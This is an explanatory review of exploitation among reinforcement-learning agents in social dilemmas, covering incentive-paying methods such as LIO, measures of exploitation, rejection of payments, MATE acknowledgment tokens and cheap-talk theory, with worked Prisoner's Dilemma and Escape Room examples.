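# Preventing exploitation among learning agents: signals, commitments and trust

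## Learning agents, social dilemmas and the terms needed

A learning agent is a program that changes its behaviour with experience to collect more reward. Such programs already set prices and route vehicles, and they increasingly work alongside other learning programs. When each learns only for its own reward, one can exploit another by leading it into behaviour that benefits only the first. Loosely, the exploited agent ends up worse off than if it had ignored the other and learned alone. Attempts to prevent exploitation draw on game theory, which has long studied promises, contracts and reputations among self-interested parties, and on reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning used to build the agents.

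### Reward, policy and return

In *Reinforcement Learning*, Kaelbling, Littman and Moore describe the field as the study of an agent that must learn how to behave by trial and error. At each step the agent observes something about its surroundings, takes an action and receives a number, called the reward, but nobody tells it which action would have been right. The agent's policy is the rule it uses to choose an action based on what it observes, and learning means changing the policy to increase the total reward.

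How they add up depends on how much later rewards count. The return is the sum of all rewards from now on, each one shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 for every step of delay:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In an example from *Reinforcement Learning: An Overview* (Murphy, 2024), the discount factor γ is 0.99 and a reward of 1 fifteen steps away counts for 0.86 now. If γ is 0, the agent considers only its next reward. We can also read γ as the probability that the interaction continues for another step. This reading matters for cooperation because a partner can repay a favour only if there is a later round.

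A common way to learn is Q-learning. For each situation s and action a the agent keeps an estimate, Q(s, a), of the return that will follow. Most of the time it takes the action with the highest estimate. Now and then it acts at random, to find out about the alternatives. After each step it corrects the estimate it has just relied on:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The term in brackets is the error, which is the reward received plus the discounted best estimate for the new situation s′, minus what the agent had expected. The learning rate α sets how much of the error the agent corrects in each update. The agent can store its estimates in a table if the problem is small, and uses a neural network to produce them if it is large. Policy-gradient methods, the main alternative, adjust the policy directly, making actions more likely when they turn out better than expected.

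### The running example

Two agents each choose to cooperate or defect at the same time, without seeing the other's choice. The first number in each cell is the row agent's reward.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Defect** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

This is a Prisoner's Dilemma with the payoffs from *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests for AI agents in such games.

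If the other agent cooperates, cooperating earns 2 and defecting earns 3. If the other agent defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting is better by exactly 1 in both cases, so predicting the other agent's choice does not help. If the other agent cooperates with probability p, cooperating earns 2p on average and defecting earns 3p + (1 − p) = 1 + 2p. Game theorists call an action strictly dominant when, like defection here, it beats the alternative whatever the others do. Both agents face the same payoffs, so both defect and each gets 1, although each would have got 2 if both had cooperated. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by 1 and raises its partner's by 2, but a purely selfish learner takes only its own payoff into account.

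The Prisoner's Dilemma is one of the social dilemmas, in which each party gains by not cooperating yet all do better if all cooperate. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues, 2017) states the conditions for two players. Mutual cooperation must give each player more than mutual defection (here 2 against 1), more than cooperating with a defector (2 against 0), and more than taking turns at defecting alone, which would average 1.5. There must also be a motive to defect, which can be greed (3 for defecting on a cooperator beats 2), fear (1 for mutual defection beats 0) or both. The running example has both motives, which makes it a demanding test because a remedy can remove one and leave the other. An agent certain that its partner would cooperate no matter what would have nothing to fear, but it would still get more by defecting.

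### When every agent is learning

When an agent learns alone in an unchanging environment, an action that has earned 2 on average will keep earning 2, so the agent's estimates settle. The standard proofs that learning converges assume such an environment. A second learner breaks this assumption because its behaviour changes as it learns, a problem called non-stationarity. For example, an agent that always defects against a partner that cooperates nine times in ten earns 2.8 a round. If the partner learns from its losses until it cooperates only one time in ten, the agent earns 1.2, although neither its policy nor the game has changed. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) makes the general point that other agents' updates alone can change an agent's expected return.

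The best policy can also change in repeated play. Against tit-for-tat, a policy that cooperates first and then copies the other agent's last move, steady cooperation earns 2 every round. Steady defection earns 3 in the first round and 1 in every later round, so cooperation has the higher discounted return for any γ above one half. But if the partner then learns to switch from tit-for-tat to constant defection, an agent that keeps cooperating earns 0 in each round after the switch.

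Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments*, write that most of what researchers know about single learners does not hold when several agents learn together. They rank algorithms by how they respond to non-stationarity, the change in an agent's environment as other agents learn. The crudest algorithms ignore it, others discard old experience faster, and the most elaborate model the other agent as something that is modelling them. Ignoring non-stationarity is common and is called independent learning, in which each agent treats the others as part of its environment. According to *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2019), such learners may never converge, apart from some special cases, though they often perform acceptably in practice. Non-stationarity also makes exploitation possible, because an agent whose partner adapts can choose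 actions for what they will teach the partner.

Most of the experiments take place in settings with more than one situation, and the standard description of these is the Markov game. In the notation of Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, it is

M = ⟨S, s₀, **A**, T, **R**, γ⟩

S is the set of possible states, and s₀ is the starting state. **A** is the set of combinations of actions the agents can take together. T gives the probability of each next state, given the current state and all the agents' actions. **R** gives each agent its own reward, and γ is the discount factor. Each agent has a policy that maps states to actions, or observations to actions if it sees only part of the state. The running example is a Markov game with a single state when it is played once. When it is repeated, the state can be the record of past moves. **R** is normally a fixed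 property of the game, but not when agents can pay one another. *Deception in Social Learning* (Chelărescu, 2021) reviews this extension.

### Cleanup and Harvest

In a matrix game an agent cooperates by choosing a single action, but in most real dilemmas it must first learn a long course of behaviour. *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) uses two games in which cooperation has to be learned in this way. Five agents move about a grid, each seeing only a 15-by-15-square window, and collect apples worth 1 each.

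In Cleanup, apples grow in an orchard that depends on a separate body of water, which fills with waste. The more waste there is, the more slowly apples grow. Each episode begins with slightly too much waste for any to grow, so an agent has to leave the orchard and clean the water. Cleaning earns no reward, and the apples that result go to whoever is in the orchard. This is a public goods problem, in which a cooperator gives something up to provide a resource that everyone shares.

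Harvest is a commons problem in which agents cooperate by picking less than they could. Apples regrow faster where other apples remain nearby, and a patch that agents have picked bare never recovers. Each agent gains by picking quickly, but the group does better if all agents leave some apples unpicked.

In both games agents can also fire a beam that fines another agent. To check that the games were dilemmas, Hughes and colleagues altered them so that some agents could not clean, or could not pick in sparse patches. They then compared what cooperators and defectors earned as the number of cooperators varied. Ordinary self-interested learners failed to find good outcomes in either game.

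Later experiments often simplify the games, so results under the same name can come from rather different games. Christoffersen and colleagues replaced the visual window with a short list of facts, such as the position of the nearest apple, and removed the beam from Harvest. They also found that Harvest with two agents is hardly a dilemma, since the grid is wide enough for the pair to keep out of each other's way.

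### What is stable and what learners reach

A Nash equilibrium is a set of policies, one for each agent, such that no agent can raise its expected return by changing only its own policy. When the agents play the running example once, mutual defection is the only Nash equilibrium. An agent that switches to cooperation while the other still defects drops from 1 to 0. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium because either agent can go from 2 to 3 by defecting. When just one agent cooperates, that agent can go from 0 to 1 by defecting.

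The definition has a gap, which is that it tests policies only from the starting state. Christoffersen and colleagues give an example from Cleanup. One agent's policy is never to clean, even if another offers a payment that would make cleaning worth its while, and so the other never offers. Neither gains by changing alone, so this is a Nash equilibrium. Yet it rests on a threat the first agent would have no reason to carry out if the payment were really on the table. Subgame-perfect equilibrium closes the gap by requiring that no agent can gain by deviating from any state, including states that play never reaches. With V for expected return, the condition is

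Vᵢ(s; πᵢ, π₋ᵢ) ≥ Vᵢ(s; πᵢ′, π₋ᵢ) for every agent i, every alternative policy πᵢ′ and every state s,

where π₋ᵢ stands for the policies of all the others. Nash equilibrium asks for this at s₀ only.

Both definitions describe a situation that no agent has reason to leave. They don't establish whether agents that start elsewhere and learn by trial and error will reach it. This hardly matters in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma, since defection is better throughout learning and independent learners tend to find it. It matters more when the game is repeated. A family of results known as the Folk Theorem shows that when play goes on long enough, almost any outcome that gives each agent more than it could secure by itself is an equilibrium. In the running example, the equilibria include steady cooperation, many lopsided arrangements and constant defection.

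Which of these outcomes learners reach can depend on whether they all learn at the same rate. *Multi-Agent Learning of Reactive Strategies in Iterated Games* (Wolfe and Plotkin, 2026) simulates 2,500 agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma whose payoffs, when doubled and raised by 1, match those of the running example. Each agent's policy had two numbers, the probability of cooperating after the partner cooperated (reciprocity) and after it defected (forgiveness). At every step, each agent shifted both numbers in the direction that most improved its own payoff against the whole population. When all agents had the same learning rate, the population ended in constant defection. When the rates varied around the same average, the population approached generous tit-for-tat, which answers cooperation with cooperation and forgives a defection a little under half the time, and payoffs came close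 to the best possible.

This happens because forgiveness collapses first in both populations, and the outcome then depends on how much reciprocity is left. Reciprocity matters because an agent in this game gains from cooperating only if its partner is at least 50 percentage points more likely to cooperate after cooperation than after defection. Slow learners still have enough reciprocity at that stage to shift the outcome toward cooperation. These agents compute exactly which change would help them, which real trial-and-error learners cannot do, so the effect may not carry over to real learners. The lesson about equilibria still holds, because the game and its equilibria were identical in the two populations.

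*Equilibrium stability as a driver of cooperation among Q-learners* (Meylahn and Schäfer, 2026) studies pairs of Q-learners that remember one round and never stop exploring. Depending on the payoffs, the game has up to three equilibria in which both learners play the same policy. One is constant defection. Another is grim trigger, which here means cooperating only after both cooperated. The third is win-stay, lose-shift, which also cooperates after both defected and so can recover from a mistake. The learners never settle on one policy, so Meylahn and Schäfer measure the share of time they spend in each. The learners stay longer at an equilibrium when the estimated gap between the best action and the other one is wide, because random fluctuations are then less likely to change which action looks better.

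Biggar, Papadimitriou and Piliouras (2026) report in *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* that after seventy years of search, no known learning rule is both quick to compute at each step and sure to reach a Nash equilibrium in every game. An earlier theorem, from *Nash, Conley, and Computation* (2022), gives a game in which no rule of any kind converges to the equilibria. Biggar and colleagues point out that its proof relies on a game with coincidences among its payoffs and on a strict notion of convergence. In games without such coincidences, some rules do converge. The simplest is to pick an equilibrium and move directly toward it, but this requires computing the equilibrium beforehand, a problem with no known efficient solution. They conjecture, but have not proved, that every such rule meets a similar obstacle.

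So a proof that some mechanism makes cooperation an equilibrium leaves half the question open. The other half takes experiments.

### Two kinds of agent

The agents in those experiments are either small neural networks that start from random behaviour or programs built on large language models. The networks used by Leibo and colleagues, for example, had two hidden layers of 32 units and trained for 40 million steps in one game. Because such networks begin with no knowledge, an experimenter can trace their final behaviour to the rewards and the learning rule, and can repeat the process from fresh starts. However, each network must be purpose-built, and Tewolde and colleagues observe that it is hard to say what "the same" agent would be under a different mechanism.

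A language model has learned from a vast body of text, and usually also from reinforcement learning on human preferences or checkable answers. It can read the rules of any game in plain words, which makes it possible to compare mechanisms. In CoopEval, the model's parameters stay fixed during play, and it adapts only through the record of recent rounds in its prompt. Tewolde and colleagues told six such agents, built on models from 2024 and 2025, to maximise their own points. In one-shot dilemmas, nearly all of them defected almost every time, but the oldest, GPT-4o, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. It is hard to know how much of this behaviour comes from reasoning about payoffs and how much from recall, since the Prisoner's Dilemma is among the most written-about games. Tewolde and colleagues suspect that its frequency in training text may help explain why the models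 did better on it than on less familiar dilemmas.

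## What exploitation is, and why refusing incentives does not cure it

In the running example, an agent that cooperates gives up 1 and adds 2 to its partner's reward. If the partner paid it between 1 and 2 for this, both would be better off. An incentive is a payment like this, in which one agent gives up some of its own reward to change another's behaviour. Programs can learn to make these payments, and pairs that do so often cooperate very well. But a payer can also exploit its partner by stopping the payments once the partner has learned to cooperate. The simplest defence is to let agents refuse payments, but in the experiment that tested this, cooperation ended along with the exploitation.

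### Learning to pay

In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2020) introduced Learning to Incentivize Others (LIO), a method in which an agent has both a policy and an incentive function. The policy chooses actions as usual. The incentive function, a separate neural network, takes in the agent's own observation and the actions the other agents have just chosen, and gives each of those agents a reward between 0 and a fixed cap. Each recipient adds these incentive rewards to its reward from the environment and learns from the sum.

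A simpler design would add "give reward" to the list of actions. The trouble is that a payment benefits the payer only after the recipient has changed its policy, usually many episodes later, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action only with rewards from the same episode. LIO instead repeats these steps:

1. The agents play an episode and pay one another.
2. Each recipient updates its policy, using its total reward.
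3. The agents play another episode with the updated policies.
4. Each payer adjusts its incentive function to raise its own reward from the environment in the new episode, minus a charge for what it paid in the old one.

In symbols, the payer changes the parameters η of its incentive function to increase

J(θ̂(η)) − α L(η)

Here θ̂ is the recipient's policy after the update, which depends on the payer's payments. J is the payer's expected return from the environment, L is the discounted sum of its payments, and α sets how much those payments count. LIO finds which way to move η by multiplying the effect of the payments on the recipient's policy by the effect of that policy change on the payer's return.

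For the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, Yang and colleagues proved that two LIO agents end up cooperating. Their payoffs are those of the running example with 3 subtracted from each. If the payer gives η_C for cooperation and η_D for defection, one update changes the recipient's probability of cooperating in proportion to

η_C − η_D − 1

where the 1 is what the recipient loses by cooperating. The payer's updates raise η_C and lower η_D at a constant rate, because its partner's cooperation is always worth 2 to it. Sooner or later the expression becomes positive for both agents, and both move toward cooperation. However, the proof leaves out the cost of paying, and the matching experiment set α to 0. When payments cost the payer nothing, it has no reason to stop them.

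Some actions do carry penalties in the Escape Room, a game that Yang and colleagues designed. In the two-agent version, both agents begin at a start position and can move to a lever or a door. An agent at the door gets 10 and ends the episode, but only if the other agent is pulling the lever. An agent loses 1 for going to the lever, or for going to the door while nobody pulls the lever, and loses nothing for staying put. The best possible total is 9, when one agent gets 10 at the door and the other loses 1 at the lever and gains nothing in return.

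Over 20 runs, LIO pairs came close to the best total of 9. Groups of three, in which two agents must pull the lever, came close to their best total of 8. Ordinary policy-gradient learners never reached a positive total. Learners with a "give reward" action sometimes solved the game, but their results varied widely between runs. In Cleanup, one LIO agent came to specialise in cleaning while the other picked nearly all the apples and rewarded the cleaner. The pair's total approached that of agents trained on their joint reward.

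### How the payment disappears

Early in training, a recipient in the Escape Room is undecided between pulling the lever and staying put. A payment of 2 for pulling leaves the recipient 1 ahead, so it pulls more often. The payer then wins more prizes, and LIO's calculation favours keeping the payment high.

Once the recipient pulls the lever nearly every time, a little more or less payment hardly changes its policy, so the first term of the payer's objective gives almost no reason to pay. The cost of paying remains, so the payer's updates begin to reduce the payment. If the recipient stopped pulling the lever as soon as the payment fell, the payer's return would drop and the payment would recover. But a learner with a settled policy rarely tries anything else, so it may keep pulling the lever long after the payment has reached zero.

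This doesn't always happen. In Yang and colleagues' Escape Room runs, the agents at the lever were still receiving payments at the end of training. The researchers had forced the agents to keep exploring by making at least one move in ten random for pairs and three in ten for groups of three. They suggest that this maintains correct payments, because the payer keeps seeing that its partner might leave the lever. But they also wrote that nobody yet knew how to stop an agent from misusing its incentive function to exploit others, and that LIO's recipients cannot reject an incentive.

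### A measure of exploitation

Chelărescu (2021), in *Mitigating Exploitation caused by Incentivization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, took up both points. The thesis measures an agent's exploitation in a given episode as

e = max(0, G_alone − G_incentives)

G_alone is the agent's return at that stage of training if the agents learn only from the environment. Chelărescu measured it by training independent actor-critic agents, which combine a policy-gradient method with a second network that estimates returns. G_incentives is the agent's return at the same stage if the agents can pay one another, including the payments it receives. If an agent would have earned 0 by learning only from the environment, but instead pulls the lever unpaid and gets −1, its exploitation is 1.

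The measure can miss exploitation when the agents used for comparison learn poorly, as they do in the original Escape Room. There, agents that learn alone do not discover that staying put is best. Each has sometimes reached the door while the other happened to be at the lever, so both learn to head for the door, and both get −1. An agent that pulls the lever for no payment also gets −1, so its measured exploitation is 0, even though its partner gets 10. If the comparison had used the best return an agent can secure by itself, which is 0 for staying put, the measure would have been 1. For this reason, Chelărescu reduced the prize to 1.1, where agents that learn alone do stay put.

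In Cleanup, the payer was the one that lost. Two LIO agents divided the labour, but the one picking apples paid the other so much for cleaning that it ended with −60 and its partner with +100. Each would have had about +5 if it had learned alone, so the payer's exploitation was 65 and the recipient's was 0. The pair's total had risen from 10 to 40, so a smaller payment could have left both at least as well off as they would have been alone, with the cleaner getting anything from 5 to 35 and the picker getting the rest. Chelărescu found that whenever the picker reduced its payments, the cleaner stopped cooperating.

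LIO's settings may explain why agents paid too little in the Escape Room and too much in Cleanup. Chelărescu kept the published values of α, the weight a payer gives to the cost of its payments when it learns how much to pay. This weight is 1 in the Escape Room but 0.0001 in Cleanup, so a payer in Cleanup would adjust its payments almost as if they were free, even though they were deducted in full from its return. Yang and colleagues report that α is hard to set. If it is too large, payments fall to zero before either the payer or the recipient has learned their effects, and if it is zero, agents make payments that serve no purpose.

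| Agent | Return learning alone | Return with incentives | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpaid lever-puller, prize 1.1 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Unpaid lever-puller, prize 10 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Lever-puller who receives exactly 1, prize 1.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Payer in Cleanup | 5 | −60 | 65 |
| Recipient in Cleanup | 5 | 100 | 0 |

In the third row, the deal gives the worker exactly its outside option, which is what an agent gets if it refuses to deal. The measure is 0, as it should be if exploitation means ending up worse off. But the worker has no reason to prefer this deal to refusing, and a single missed payment would leave it worse off than if it had refused.

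The result also depends on Chelărescu's choice to compare against a case where both agents learn alone. An agent that alone refuses incentives still faces a partner that offers them and may pay others, and with many agents this can be a very different situation. The result also depends on measuring each episode separately. An agent that received 2 for pulling the lever in a thousand episodes and nothing in the next hundred would count as exploited throughout those hundred, although over its whole training it would be well ahead of an agent that stayed put.

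### Unfairness, deception and exploitability

A deal can be unfair without being exploitative. In the original Escape Room, a payment of 1 leaves the worker with 0 and the payer with 9. Most people would call that lopsided, but the worker is no worse off than if it had stayed put. Chelărescu calls a payment fair if it at least covers what the recipient gives up by cooperating, which leaves open how to divide the rest. LIO limits the division because Yang and colleagues capped payments at 2 in this game, so the worker could gain at most 1 of the 9 that the pair earned together.

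Deception is also distinct from exploitation. In the review that preceded the thesis, Chelărescu takes an older definition of deception, false communication that tends to benefit the communicator, and applies it to agents that hide their intentions or lead others to believe that a bad policy is in their interest. A payer that gives 2 for each pull of the lever and later gives nothing can exploit its partner without sending a false message. An agent can also deceive without exploiting anyone, if it sends a false message that nobody acts on.

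The review's evidence that payments enable deception consists mostly of warnings from researchers who designed such methods. Its most striking result, a drop in a cooperative team's win rate from 98.9% to 0% in the video game StarCraft II, came from a different kind of attack, in which an adversary manipulated what one team member observed. *PIMbot* (2023) comes closer to deception by payment, describing how an adversarial robot can send fake incentives far larger than anything the environment offers to discourage other robots from acting at all. This works because the recipients do not check the payments. Chelărescu's measure would not reflect the damage, since it counts payments at face value, and a robot that sat idle collecting fake rewards would appear to be doing very well.

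Exploitability is a standard term in zero-sum games for how much a policy could lose to an opponent that plays the best reply. Always playing rock in rock-paper-scissors is exploitable, even if the current opponent never plays paper. Chelărescu's measure instead compares what an agent actually got with what it would have got alone.

In a zero-sum game, an agent gives up nothing by refusing every deal a competent opponent would offer, because one side's gain is the other's loss. But in a social dilemma, two agents that protect themselves this way both miss the gains from cooperation.

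### What happened when agents could refuse

Chelărescu gave LIO agents a reject action in the Escape Room with a prize of 1.1. An agent that rejects discards all payments sent to it at that moment, and the senders still lose what they paid. Chelărescu hoped that these losses would teach payers to offer at least what the lever costs. The thesis formally defines rejecting as an alternative to moving, but its conclusion describes agents doing both at once.

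Agents that learned alone both stayed at the start and got 0. Two ordinary LIO agents divided the labour, but one kept the whole prize while the other continued pulling the lever after the incentives stopped. With the reject action, neither agent was exploited, but the agent offering incentives never settled on an adequate one. Both agents stayed at the start and got 0, the same result as learning alone.

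A fair payment has to lie between 1 and 1.1, which left the payer very little room to find one. The worker loses 1 by going to the lever, so the payment has to be at least 1. The payer collects 1.1, so it loses if it gives more than that. In the original game, by the same reasoning, any payment from 1 to 10 would be fair, although LIO's cap would restrict it to between 1 and 2.

Rejections narrow the range of workable payments further. Suppose the recipient rejects a share q of the payments, on purpose or while exploring. It keeps (1 − q)p on average from a payment p, so p must be at least 1/(1 − q) to cover the cost of the lever. The payment still cannot exceed 1.1, because the payer loses the rejected payments too. No payment meets both conditions once q exceeds 1/11, or about 9%. With a prize of 10 and a cap of 2, a workable payment exists as long as the recipient rejects no more than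 half.

Random moves eliminate much of the payer's remaining gain. In LIO's published settings for two agents, one move in ten is still chosen at random from the three positions, so even a fully trained worker misses the lever about once in fifteen tries. The payer loses 1 with each miss because it makes a useless trip to the door. The average loss is about 0.07 per episode, while the most the payer can gain is 0.1.

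These calculations are inferences from the rules and settings, not measurements, but they suggest that the experiment is a poor test of whether refusal would also destroy cooperation when there is more to share. A fairer test would use the uneven version of the Escape Room that Yang and colleagues also describe, in which only one agent can use the door and only the other can pull the lever. The prize is still 10, and the agent at the lever gains nothing without payment, so it should stay put if it learned alone. This would give a clear comparison and a range of workable payments at least 90 times as wide.

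A wider range would not solve every problem, though. LIO's incentives are never negative, so rejecting one can never raise an agent's immediate reward. Rejection can only help later, either because the agent has avoided learning a habit that will lower its reward or because the agent offering the incentive starts to offer more. Both effects take many episodes to appear. Yang and colleagues gave up on a "give reward" action because of this delay, and a reject action learned in the ordinary way has the same problem.

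An agent also has nothing to reject once the payments stop, which is when exploitation begins. The reject action probably prevented exploitation by interfering with learning earlier. The recipient discarded some of its payments, so it never learned to pull the lever reliably, and the payer never reached the point where it could stop paying.

### A refusal that looks ahead

Chelărescu proposed fixing this by giving recipients the same foresight that LIO gives payers. The recipient would have a separate rejection function. After an episode, it would update its policy using the payments it had accepted, play again, and then adjust the rejection function based on how well the new policy did. That way, it could learn that accepting a certain payment leads to a policy that makes it worse off.

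There appears to be no published implementation. The closest work is probably *Adaptive Incentive Design with Multi-Agent Meta-Gradient Reinforcement Learning*, a 2021 paper in which a central designer anticipates how its incentives will affect the agents' learning. This method outperformed simpler designs on several benchmarks, but the foresight belongs to the designer giving the incentives rather than the agents receiving them.

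If someone builds a rejection function, looking one update ahead may not be enough. In the early episodes the worker receives 2 for something that costs 1, so accepting looks right, and it still does after the next update. The harm comes much later, when the worker's policy has settled and the payment falls. Yang and colleagues raise the same concern about payers, and suggest calculating an incentive's effect through a whole sequence of the recipient's updates. A recipient would also have to predict how the payer's incentive function will change, so it would need a model of the payer as well as of its own learning.

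A payer may also be able to make refusal unprofitable. *(Almost) Free Incentivized Exploration from Decentralized Learning Agents* (2021) considers recipients that plan ahead and may refuse at first in order to accept later. It proposes a rule called Take-or-Ban, under which an agent that fails to follow an incentive forfeits later ones. The paper proves that following every incentive is then each agent's best course, whatever learning algorithm it uses. The payer in that setting wants agents to try out options, and the problem is not a social dilemma, but the lesson about bargaining carries over. Being able to refuse gives a recipient little power against a payer that has committed to making no further offers after a refusal.

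### Rejection with a penalty

Instead of discarding a payment, a dissatisfied agent could penalise whoever sent it. Phan, Sommer and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Cooperation from Mutual Acknowledgment Exchange*, built a system of this kind, called MATE. After every step, each agent checks whether things have gone at least as well as it expected:

r + γV(next) − V(now) ≥ 0

where r is its reward and V is its own estimate of future return. If the condition holds, it sends a token worth a fixed amount x to its neighbours, as a kind of thank-you. Each recipient then repeats the check with x added to its reward. If it now does at least as well as expected, it accepts and sends back +x. Otherwise it rejects and sends back −x. Each agent learns from its reward plus the largest token it received and the lowest response it got.

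Suppose two agents in the running example have been cooperating, each expects 2 a round, and a token is worth 1. If both cooperate again, both send tokens and both accept. Each gains 1 from the token it receives and 1 from having its own accepted, so it learns from a reward of 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. If one defects, it gets 3 from the game and sends a token. Its partner gets 0 from the game and 1 from the token, which is less than the 2 it expects, so it rejects the token and sends none of its own. The partner learns from 0 + 1 = 1. The defector loses 1 for the rejection and learns from 3 − 1 = 2, which is less than the 4 it would have received by cooperating.

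MATE's rejection differs from Chelărescu's. An agent that rejects a token still keeps the token's value, while the sender takes a loss that its learning rule registers immediately. But sending the token doesn't reduce the sender's own reward, because the system creates the token's value instead of transferring it between agents. This makes cooperation easier to obtain than if tokens came out of the agents' own returns.

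Phan and colleagues compared MATE with other methods, running each 20 times. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, MATE reached about the same high level of cooperation as LIO. In Coin, an agent gains 1 for taking any coin, but if the coin is another agent's colour, that other agent loses 2. MATE earned the highest total reward in this game with two agents and with four. LIO came second, and its results with two agents suggested that one agent was taking most of the coins and rewarding the other for keeping away. In Harvest with twelve agents, LIO and the other learning methods improved at first, then declined as the agents fought over apples, while MATE remained stable. These results depend on the version of the check given above. A simpler check, which compared each reward with the agent's past average, led to mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

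The penalty affects only agents that send tokens and take the responses into account. In the worked example, an agent that never sent a token would get 3 whether it cooperated or defected. Phan and colleagues tested several such departures from the rules, with one agent deviating at a time. In Coin with four agents, each departure lowered the group's total, though it stayed above that of agents without tokens. In Harvest, where agents exchange tokens only with those in sight, a single deviator made no difference. They measured group totals and, in Harvest, how evenly the agents shared them. They did not compare what each agent earned with what it would have earned alone, so nobody knows whether the deviators exploited the rest in Chelărescu's sense.

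The 2022 system already included the penalty. The longer version, *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024), tests how large the tokens should be and explains that the penalty matters because it affects the sender's reward immediately, while agents change their policies slowly. Phan and colleagues compare MATE to tit-for-tat because it begins with a friendly gesture, penalises at once and does not keep penalising past behaviour.

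In Coin with four agents, tokens worked well only at a value of 1, equal to the reward for a coin. With larger tokens, a single agent often bribed all the others to move away and then took the coins itself. In Harvest, values from 0.5 to 2 all worked, but at 4 most agents had too little reason to pick apples, because they got more reward by exchanging tokens while doing nothing. Those agents collected plenty of reward, but it was created out of nothing, much like that of the robots that receive fake incentives.

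Later work has tried to set the size of the tokens automatically. *MEDIATE* (2024) has agents agree on token values, and it did better than fixed tokens in several social dilemmas. Altmann, Phan and colleagues (2026) point out that methods with fixed incentives lose cooperation when the environment's rewards change, even if mutual cooperation is still possible. *Social Influence-Based Mutual Acknowledgement Token Exchange (Student Abstract)* (Mizuno, Namikoshi and Sakurai, 2026) reports that a version with adaptive tokens outperformed MATE in a setting with four agents. In this version, agents share signals about how well they are doing and penalise themselves when rewards become unequal.

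### What refusal leaves out

Suppose a payer in the Escape Room offers 0.8 for pulling the lever and the worker rejects it. The payer learns that 0.8 may be too little, but not whether 0.9, 1 or 1.5 would be enough, or whether the worker was only exploring. Even if the worker never rejected offers at random, finding its price to within 0.1 in a range from 0 to 2 could take five offers, and the payer would lose the rejected ones. A message stating the price would take one step. But a worker that would accept 1 has a reason to ask for more, so the payer needs a way to tell whether the message is true. Similarly, a response of −x in MATE indicates that the token was not enough, but not how much would have been.

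Knowing the price would not make the payer keep paying. In the Escape Room, each payer decides what to give after seeing what the other agents have done, when the worker has already taken the penalty for pulling the lever. A payer that considered only the present episode would give nothing, and a worker that foresaw this would stay put. LIO avoids this problem for a while because its payments also affect what the worker does in later episodes, but this reason to pay weakens as the worker's policy settles. The worker can protect itself only if the payer commits to the payment before the work begins, and the ability to refuse incentives does not provide that commitment. A result on gifts, discussed later with contracts, shows that allowing voluntary payments does not change a game's equilibria.

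A binding payment also has to protect the payer. The apple-picker in Cleanup lost 60 through payments it made itself, and letting its partner refuse them would not have helped it. An agreed price could have helped both agents by limiting what the picker paid and guaranteeing the cleaner a minimum.

Refusal also makes poor use of partners' payment histories. The reject action discards every payment at a given moment, whoever sent it. Earlier episodes affect it only through gradual changes in the agent's policy, so the agent has no separate record of which partners kept paying after the work became routine. MATE deliberately keeps no record of earlier penalties. A worker with a record of each partner's payments could accept a low first payment from an agent that had always paid before, and stay away from the lever when a known defaulter made a generous offer. In his review, Chelărescu lists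 agents that accept or reject incentives according to the giver's reputation among the directions for future work.

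## Promises and other costless messages

If the worker in the Escape Room could state its price, the payer would not have to find it by trial and error. The worker might also go to the lever more readily if the payer could promise to keep paying. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk when they cost nothing to send, bind nobody and cannot be checked when they arrive. Cheap talk can help agents whose interests largely agree, but it does little for an agent whose partner gains by misleading it.

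Cheap talk leaves a speaker free to say anything now and do anything later. A payer that announces "I will give you 2" can still give nothing. Commitment limits what the speaker can do later, as when the payer first hands the 2 to a third party that releases it when the worker pulls the lever. Evidence limits what the speaker can say now, as when the payer shows a record of past payments that it could not have altered. *Algorithmic Cheap Talk* (Babichenko, Talgam-Cohen and colleagues, 2024) describes economists as studying all three cases separately. In the commitment case, the speaker commits beforehand to a rule for what it will report in each situation. In the evidence case, it cannot send a false message.

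### How far interests must overlap

Crawford and Sobel set out the basic theory in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). One agent knows something, a second agent chooses an action, and both care about the result. Their standard example fits a worker that knows its own cost and a payer that sets the payment. Suppose the cost t is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The payer wants a payment a that just covers the cost, and the worker wants b more than that:

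payer's loss = (a − t)²  worker's loss = (a − t − b)²

Exact reports fail whenever b is above 0. If b is 0.1 and the payer believes every report, a worker with a cost of 0.5 will report 0.6. If the payer learns to subtract 0.1, the worker has a reason to add 0.2, and so on.

A vaguer message can survive. Let the worker say "low" if its cost is below some boundary x, and "high" otherwise. The payer then pays the middle of the range it has heard, x/2 or (1 + x)/2. The boundary holds if a worker whose cost is exactly x likes both payments equally, which means that x + b lies halfway between them:

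x + b = (1 + 2x)/4, so x = ½ − 2b

With b at 0.1, the boundary is 0.3 and the payments are 0.15 and 0.65. A worker with a cost of 0.2 would like to be paid 0.3, which is closer to 0.15 than to 0.65, so it truthfully says "low". When b is 0.01, up to seven categories are possible. When b reaches ¼, the boundary falls to 0 and messages give the payer no information. Messages can therefore convey more when the two agents' interests are closer.

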